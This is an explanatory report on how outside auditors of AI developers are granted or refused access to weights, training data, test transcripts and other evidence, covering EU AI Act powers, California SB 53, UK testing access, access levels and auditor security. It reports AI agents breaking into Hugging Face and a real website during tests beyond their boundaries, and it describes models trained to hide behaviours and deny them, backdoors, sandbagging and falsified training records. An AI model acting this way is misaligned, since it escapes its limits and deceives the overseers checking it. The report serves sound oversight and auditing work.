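# Denying auditors access to secret or dual-use evidence when AI development is verified

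## What auditors ask to see and the grounds for refusing them

In AI governance, as in arms control, verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a rule or whether its claim is true. An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks claims about its AI systems; under a treaty, the auditor is called an inspector. The company or state being checked is the inspected party. An auditor might check a developer's claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or that certain material never entered the training data. The developer holds most of the evidence and has good reasons to keep some of it secret.

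Suppose a developer announces that it removed virology papers from the data before training its newest model. An auditor asks for the training records, and the developer objects, with reason, that they would give away its method. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for signed records of how a model was made, lists what such a file would contain: the datasets and the rules for sampling from them, the training scripts, the software versions, settings such as batch size, the type of chip, and the start and end times. A rival with that file would know a good deal about how to repeat the run. But the auditor needs the same file, because any virology papers still in the data would appear in the dataset entries. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI governance, describes this problem as the signal and the secret travelling together.

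### Who does the asking

No treaty body inspects AI development yet, but older arms control treaties offer models for one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reviews a database of 33 arms control treaties and finds that under some of them states inspect each other. Under one such treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Other treaties rely on a standing organisation, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 international civil servants, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year.

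Within countries, regulators mostly set standards and punish breaches. They seldom audit directly, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Government institutes do more hands-on work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

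Companies also bring in private firms and nonprofits. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside an AI company for a period with access to internal systems. The nonprofit METR sent two people to OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. They and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Unlike treaty inspectors, who have a right of entry, these auditors have only the access their contract gives them. The company also chooses its auditor, a concern that experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in October 2026.

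### What the evidence can show

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of access an auditor might want, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. To examine how a developer built a system, auditors mostly need weights and checkpoints, source code, training data, logs of computing use, results of dangerous-capability tests, incident records, and interviews with staff.

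An auditor with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do much more than question it and read its replies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which tampering with a model's internals brought out dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, and a series of them shows when an ability or a bad habit appeared. That matters because the last checkpoint can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, since the trouble arose much earlier in development. (Apollo sells and performs this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest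 in the conclusion, but the point about timing stands without it.)

Checkpoints also let an auditor test the training record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes picking random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerunning the declared training from the earlier one, and checking whether it produces the later one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if the record of a run is complete, rerunning parts of it can check practically every property, including the model's architecture, settings and data. However, a developer could cheat by submitting "training" code that does no training and instead overwrites the weights with the expected ones.

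The auditor also has to read the source code, because training scripts and configuration files show what procedure the developer ran and what it rewarded the model for doing. In October 2026, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

Training data lets an auditor estimate what a model may have learned and whether the developer's filters worked. Charnock and colleagues describe several levels of disclosure. A company might name only the topics it excluded, estimate how much risky material got past the filters, or, at the most, let the auditor run controlled searches of the datasets. In the virology case, a search would test the claim that a list of excluded topics merely repeats.

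Auditors also ask for logs of computing use, in case the developer trained a model it never disclosed. If an auditor knows how many chips a company has and can account for nine tenths of their capacity, a hidden training run can have used at most the remaining tenth. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rely on the quantity of computing power being finite and knowable, but concede that chips made or bought in secret would make the calculation wrong. Brundage and colleagues add that tracking computing use properly is hard, and that in lighter audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

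Results of dangerous-capability tests show what the developer found when it tried to get its model to help with, for example, a cyberattack. Summary scores are weak evidence because they don't show whether the model lacks a capability or wasn't tested properly. Full transcripts let an auditor tell which is true, and can also reveal that a developer reported only the scores obtained with safeguards on.

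Incident records show whether a publicly known failure was an isolated case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That count comes from a litigant, but auditors could settle such a claim with incident records, which they could not do with the finished model alone.

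Staff interviews give auditors information that nobody wrote down and let them compare written procedures with what people do. Their value depends a lot on who chooses the interviewees. Under Apollo Research's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI chooses them.

### The grounds for refusal

Grounds for refusal tend to be grouped together. Mother Jones reports that the same agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds need to be considered separately, because each concerns a different person who must not learn the secret.

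The concern with commercial secrets is that they could reach a competitor. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who reviews several companies may pass on know-how without meaning to. But the information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can be the same information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk, according to a third person, who told Reuters they knew of past dealings with the companies.

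Developers worry about the security of the weights because anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying to train it. Securing the file does not fully solve the problem, because an outsider who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may work out its size and architecture, and one with deeper access might reconstruct some of the weights.

States also have secrets to keep from hostile governments. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a military base to examine nuclear weapons, for example, also learn about the base's vulnerabilities. An AI treaty would face the same tradeoff over the location of chips, because inspectors would want to check that every chip is where the state declared it, and the list of locations would also be useful to an attacker. Export controls may also forbid a company to show certain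 information to foreign auditors.

Hazardous information, meaning findings that would help someone cause harm if they spread, is a worse problem than commercial secrets because it can't safely be made public. A transcript of a biological test may discuss particular pathogens, and a transcript of a safeguard test may show how to get past the safeguard. An auditor's promise not to work for a competitor doesn't reduce the risk of that harm.

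Privacy law limits access to some datasets that contain other people's personal data, such as users' stored conversations. A developer that refuses access on this ground may not be protecting any secret of its own, and may have no power to waive the objection.

Technical infeasibility differs from the other grounds for refusal because the developer claims only that disclosure cannot be done, or not in time, rather than that it would hurt anyone. Sometimes that is true. Secure enclaves, parts of a computer that process data its owner and other users cannot read, are one proposed way of giving auditors deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that they still require every party to be online at once. But an outsider can't easily tell whether disclosure is impossible or merely inconvenient, so an auditor would do well to ask for the engineering reason.

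### Two senses of dual-use

Refusals about states and weapons are often justified by calling something dual-use, which means usable for both civilian and harmful ends. People apply the term both to equipment and AI models and to knowledge, and these two uses cause different problems.

Daley illustrates dual-use equipment with an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can examine the fermenter without harming anyone, and may still not know what it is for. Dual-use knowledge, however, is exposed as soon as an auditor reads it. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge, so the auditor can have as much reason as the developer to keep material secret.

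A data centre is dual-use, like a fermenter, but more so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast it with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation. But the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so the inspector must judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures never required.

Harack, Trager and colleagues note that even with substantial data on how hardware is running, it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work it is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Inspectors therefore need more detailed access. Daley writes that a monitor checking whether one training run stayed under a limit might want the chip inventory, the way the chips connect, the network traffic and the training job itself. The monitor could also learn how fast a state can mobilise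 computing power and which sites serve its national-security agencies, whereas testing a sample for sarin reveals very little else.

### Seeing, removing and publishing

An inspected party can separately refuse auditors permission to read a document, take away a copy or publish what it contains. A developer afraid of theft cares most about copies, while one afraid of spreading a dangerous method may let a cleared specialist read and copy everything but still object to a single paragraph in the public report. Brundage and colleagues build on this separation by suggesting that companies show certain material only on their premises and only to part of the audit team. They also suggest giving the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. The on-site arrangement resembles managed access in arms control, where inspectors enter a protected place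 under limits that hide unrelated secrets.

OpenAI gives Apollo Research access to internal evidence but restricts what it can publish. In November 2026 the two announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions, though OpenAI keeps the right to withhold material on the grounds quoted above. A month earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports, but that its standard practice is to redact confidential information. Apollo may therefore read a training record that settles a question and be unable to publish it. It did secure the right to explain in public the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of the eventual report should at least be able to learn that something is missing.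 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the arrangement.

An auditor can also be allowed to report a company's claim publicly without seeing the evidence for it. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI gave METR an attestation, a formal written confirmation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report this publicly, but the attestation did not give it the results to check.

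## Finding out what right of access the law gives

METR had no legal power to demand the test results behind OpenAI's attestation, but a regulator may have that power. An auditor who is refused evidence therefore needs to know who could legally demand it, whether secrecy would excuse the developer from handing it over, who would settle a dispute, and what consequences the developer would face if it kept refusing.

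The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator demand documents and hands-on access to a model, and fine a company that withholds them. California's SB 53 mainly governs what developers publish. In the UK, a government institute tests models only with developers' agreement.

| Regime | Who may demand evidence | Is secrecy a ground for refusal? | Who settles a dispute | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
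| EU AI Act: documents and information | The European Commission | Article 91 contains no such exception | The Commission, under review by the EU's Court of Justice | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: access to a model | The Commission, which may appoint outside experts | Article 92 contains no such exception | The Commission, under review by the Court of Justice | The same |
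| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but companies that sign promise to use outside evaluators | It is not one of the two exemptions | The Commission, when it checks compliance with the Act | Nothing for breaking the code alone; the fines above for breaking the Act |
| California's SB 53 | The act gives auditors no right to demand anything | Yes, in the documents that developers publish | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
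| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Nobody; the institute can only ask | A developer may refuse for any reason | Nobody | No legal penalty |

### Asking for documents in the EU

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

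That May, the Commission still depended on companies to offer it access. OpenAI had offered it a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had set off a debate over AI and cybersecurity, but had not gained access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission can now compel developers to supply information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it may request the documentation that the Act already obliges a developer to draw up, and any other information necessary to assess whether the developer complies. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer "shall supply" the information. The article contains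 no exception for trade secrets, security or hazardous information.

A developer could still dispute how much information is "necessary" for the Commission to have. In the virology example, it couldn't refuse to provide the training records merely because they would be useful to a rival. But it could offer only the dataset entries, arguing that the Commission doesn't need batch sizes and software versions to find out whether virology papers were in the data. The Commission can answer by explaining what it would do with the rest of the records.

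A private auditor can't use Article 91, because the power belongs to the Commission. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. Anyone else has to persuade the AI Office. The office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

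### Getting access to the model

The European Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model under *Article 92* when documents are not enough to establish whether a developer complies, or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may ask for access through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model) or by other technical means, including the source code.

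In July 2026, the European Commission specified what access it can request. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not leave in place technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

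The Commission can even make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Here the Commission needs secrecy, because a developer that could read the test questions could train its model on them.

The regulation's list doesn't include training data or old checkpoints. The list isn't exhaustive, but the whole procedure concerns access to a model, so an auditor who wants to know what went into the model would do better to have the Commission request the records under Article 91.

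Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the Commission a right to enter a developer's premises. But for some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The legal basis is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, which gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that enforces product safety rules. Officials could therefore enter a company's offices to examine its chatbot, but would have to rely on Articles 91 and 92 to examine the underlying model.

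Private auditors can take part in an evaluation if the Commission appoints them as independent experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert had contracts with that or any other developer in at least the previous twelve months. Apollo Research would have to explain its agreement with OpenAI. The rule doesn't bar Apollo, but the auditors who know the companies best will face the most questions about their independence.

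Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. The developer may object that an expert fails the Act's criteria, but its objection can end the appointment only if it proves the failure "manifestly and unequivocally".

### Keeping the secret after handing it over

EU law deals with secrecy mostly by restricting what officials do with evidence once they have it. Under *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, everyone who applies the law should protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information, and Article 78 makes this a legal duty.

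Critics think companies can use that duty to avoid scrutiny. A commentary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 holds regulators to an undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting that something is confidential. This was a prediction about the Act, since the Commission had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models until a year later. But it identifies a weakness in any system where companies lose nothing by claiming secrecy.

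Under the implementing regulation, claiming secrecy takes more work. The Commission can require a company to mark each passage it considers secret, justify the claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version, and provide a description of each redaction that others may read. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first warn the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission has to give a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing anything.

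These rules apply to documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. They determine who else may see a document the Commission already holds, so a developer can't cite them to withhold a document from the Commission.

The company under investigation has a right to answer the case against it, but the Commission's file can include material from competitors or outside evaluators. The regulation therefore lets a short list of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted file. The company engages them, but they must not be its employees and must not tell it what they read.

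The Commission can require that they read the documents on its premises. If one of them goes to work for the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if even this arrangement would do too much harm.

Auditors should know about this before they volunteer evidence, because by volunteering it they agree to disclosure on these terms. Suppose an auditor sends the Commission a transcript that shows how to get past a safeguard. The regulation protects "business secrets and other confidential information" but doesn't mention hazardous information, so the auditor would have to mark the dangerous passages and argue that they count as confidential.

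### What refusal costs in the EU

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that ignores a request for information, answers it falsely or incompletely, or refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for the biggest developers, since it exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

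Before any fine, the developer receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can then cancel, lower or raise the fine. It can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Because the Commission demands access to a model by formal decision, a developer that finds the demand excessive could challenge it without waiting for a fine.

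Some developers may worry more about losing sales. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the EU market. It must show a prima facie breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Refusing to hand over documents might count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of that risk.

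Stalling doesn't gain a developer much either. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI systems, a company needn't answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer.

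Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. The developer must supply the information and can be punished under Article 101 for failing to comply with a request, whatever the request is called. Mondaq accordingly describes the August requests as legally binding.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security, including how companies used outside evaluators and monitored their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not say which companies had received them. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that in October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as two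 of the recipients.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers that summer's break-ins by AI agents. If the Act doesn't cover them, a developer could refuse questions about them without claiming that anything was secret.

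Both companies answered the August requests. On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained to reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe.

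Virkkunen also said that even the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. A legal right to information is of little use in those cases, because a company can't hand over a record it never made. The Commission's November questions did address this problem, covering reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

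Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market. They complain that the Act's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission already has much of the legal power for this, but by late November it was publicly reported to have used that power only to ask questions.

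### Military systems and the Code of Practice

A developer that works for the armed forces may have grounds to refuse an access request entirely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company.

Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a dual-use model to both an army and hospitals can't take the whole model outside the Act by pointing to the army, though a system that only the army uses would be outside it. People will argue about cases in between because, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out, national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the exclusion doesn't mention.

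The EU also has a Code of Practice for civilian models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by signing the code or in some other way.

Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, lists two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that has already met the code's requirements, and the other is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. Secrecy is not an exemption. But a developer could offer terms so restrictive that no qualified evaluator would accept them, and then claim the second exemption. The AI Office would need to see those terms to know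 whether the developer had made a serious effort to find an evaluator.

### Redacted documents in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. It expressly allows them to redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

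The redaction rule applies to the public copy. The act doesn't give outside auditors a right to the unredacted copy, and it doesn't require an audit. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives some material, including reports of critical safety incidents and developers' summaries of their conclusions about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give the developer's account without the supporting evidence.

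Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company that the EU could fine up to 3% of its turnover. The duty to keep the full text may matter more, because the text should still exist if a court later orders the developer to produce it.

### When a government forbids access

In the autumn of 2026, developers that had been willing to let a foreign evaluator test their models came under pressure from their own government to refuse. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without having let the UK AI Security Institute test it, despite the institute's long-standing arrangements with the major developers. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic said it had not given any organisation outside the US access.

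Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

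That explanation is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the month. De Zoete also confirmed in the letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had not applied it to every model.

It is also unclear whether the policy was the reason for the refusal over Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that it was. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

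None of these accounts cites a law that the companies would have broken by sharing the models. Politico described a request, while Bloomberg described a policy that required White House approval first. The difference hardly mattered to the institute, because it had no legal right of access to invoke in either case.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He said he was very confident that it would be able to test the latest generation of models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

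## Weighing a refusal against the risk of disclosure

An auditor who is refused evidence has to argue that seeing it is worth the risk, whether or not they have a legal right of access. Judging a refusal means weighing what the auditor would miss without the evidence against the harm that sharing it could cause.

### What auditors miss when they see less

An auditor with too little access can overlook a model's dangerous ability. The auditor can also overestimate a danger, for example because they had no time to rerun a faulty test. Refusing access can therefore hurt a developer whose model is safe.

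Charnock and colleagues divide the access that outside evaluators might receive into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question it, including checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch off safety filters | Topics excluded from training, the standing instructions given to the model, assertions about internal test results | Abilities and hidden triggers that the auditor's questions don't happen to bring out |
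| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it further on the auditor's own data; see how probable the model found each word it produced | How the developer ran its internal tests | Behaviour visible only in the model's internal workings; errors that only full test transcripts would show |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change its internal states; train it towards a goal the auditor sets | Full test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | Models the developer never disclosed; falsified records |

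An AL1 auditor can miss a lot, including hidden triggers, or backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and nobody can try every input. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws would remain very hard to find by questioning the model even if the auditor had the whole training dataset, so more documents don't make up for less access to the model.

An AL2 auditor can train the model further, which may bring out abilities that safety training suppressed. An AL3 auditor can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

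Charnock and colleagues suggest access level AL1 for a minor model update, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They assume the auditor has at least 20 working days at every level, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Even an AL3 auditor examines only the models the developer hands over. Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale of four assurance levels for audits of whole companies. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks on the audit and takes most of the company's statements on trust, so the auditor can't detect intentional concealment. At the next level, months of work might reveal that a company reported only its best test results, but the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively lying.

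An auditor at the third level could examine anything over several years and would catch most concealment. The fourth level is meant to work even against someone determined to cheat. Neither level was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They very roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two.

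### Whether deeper access finds more

In June 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues published a conference paper titled *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Developers have since widened access somewhat. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. But by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

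Researchers have since measured how much different kinds of access help auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to them. Another AI model then audited them, with a fixed amount of work allowed and ten guesses at what was hidden.

The AI auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. This is still black-box access, though an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it.

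Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped less. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool meant to steer models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

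These results qualify the 2024 argument but don't refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the AI auditor sometimes neglected a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output. A human specialist might do better. The experiment also used behaviours planted in a fairly small open model, and these may be easier or harder to find than a dangerous ability in a leading model.

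A model's internals can contain evidence that its answers don't. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was asked to state the user's gender. It replied that it had no information, while its internal activity showed strong signals for "female". The paper's examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how often examining internals works.

If an auditor wants the model's weights, the developer can therefore reasonably ask which method the auditor will use and what that method has found before. If the developer still refuses, the auditor should at least ask for more flexible ways of questioning the model, since these produced the largest gains in *AuditBench*.

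### What can go wrong when auditors have access

A developer that shares evidence has to rely on the auditor's security. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server's app, written with AI, was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gave the agent access to a developer's models.

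Over three weeks the attacker used METR's key to consume credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that METR didn't lose that sum in cash, because the developer had given it the credits for free. METR therefore had no bill to watch, which helps explain why it was slow to notice. It also had no spending limit, and its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages. But the key gave access only to publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

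In May, attackers began a sustained campaign against METR's public systems. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried login details in bulk and sent staff phishing messages.

Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

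The attackers had probed the same entry point. In principle they could have read the sensitive outputs, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained any non-public data. It also reports no exposure of its most sensitive class of information, which includes developers' training methods and internal incidents.

This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing the post to several AI companies it works with, but an outside security firm validated its findings about the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A developer could still cite the May incident as a reason for caution, because sensitive material was already in the wrong database before any attack.

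Auditors can also cause harm without leaking anything. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents that occurred that summer while outside evaluators were testing models with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access to make a cyber test realistic, and some of them went beyond the test's boundary and used real outside services. At the security company Irregular, a mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name.

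AL1 already lets auditors switch off safety filters, so a developer that limits an auditor to black-box access still runs this kind of risk and has to check how the auditor will contain the model.

### Vetting people and securing rooms

METR sorts the data it handles into four classes. The least sensitive covers what it has already published, and the second covers unpublished results and keys for public models. The third covers unreleased models, models without safeguards and hidden reasoning. The most sensitive covers companies' secrets, such as model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR applies stricter controls to the last two classes so that staff can work more freely with the rest.

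METR also has a confidentiality policy with six levels for everything from funding to policy work. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to a colleague who knows which model it is. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry displayed outside a meeting room. Staff shouldn't even confirm that they *lack* access to a model, because people could then work out which models they can access.

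METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, then trains them one-to-one, including mock questioning about secrets. Some evidence may need more vetting than an auditor can do itself. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at the highest level they define may require government security clearances. For less sensitive work, Charnock and colleagues suggest screening staff, escorting visitors, using accounts that expire automatically and recording every file opened.

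Vetting reduces the chance that an auditor will try to take a secret, and a secure reading room makes it harder to succeed. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors work in rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Auditors would leave their phones outside a guarded, soundproof room shielded against electronic signals, and inside they would have full access to the model.

They were responding to leaks that had come from sharing models with outsiders. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company that had received a copy. Earlier, Meta's LLaMA had appeared on a public forum a week after its announcement, though only researchers and partners were supposed to receive it. None of these recipients was an auditor, but an auditor with a copy of the weights could leak them in the same way.

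A locked-down laptop is a cheaper option than a secure room. It has no USB port or printer connection and only displays work running on the developer's computers. Both arrangements slow auditing, but Volkov and colleagues don't know whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

### Large secrets and small ones

Reading rooms and locked-down laptops work partly by limiting how much data can leave. How well they protect a secret depends on its size.

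A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, occupies about one terabyte (a trillion bytes) if each parameter takes one byte. If the auditor's connection could send out only one megabyte (a million bytes) per day, leaking the whole model would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. Even with a limit a thousand times looser, it would take nearly three years.

A written training method might occupy 50 kilobytes, which the same connection could send in little more than an hour. A summary of the main idea would fit in a single message, as would a hazardous laboratory protocol. The API key stolen from METR was even smaller, and an auditor can memorize a release date.

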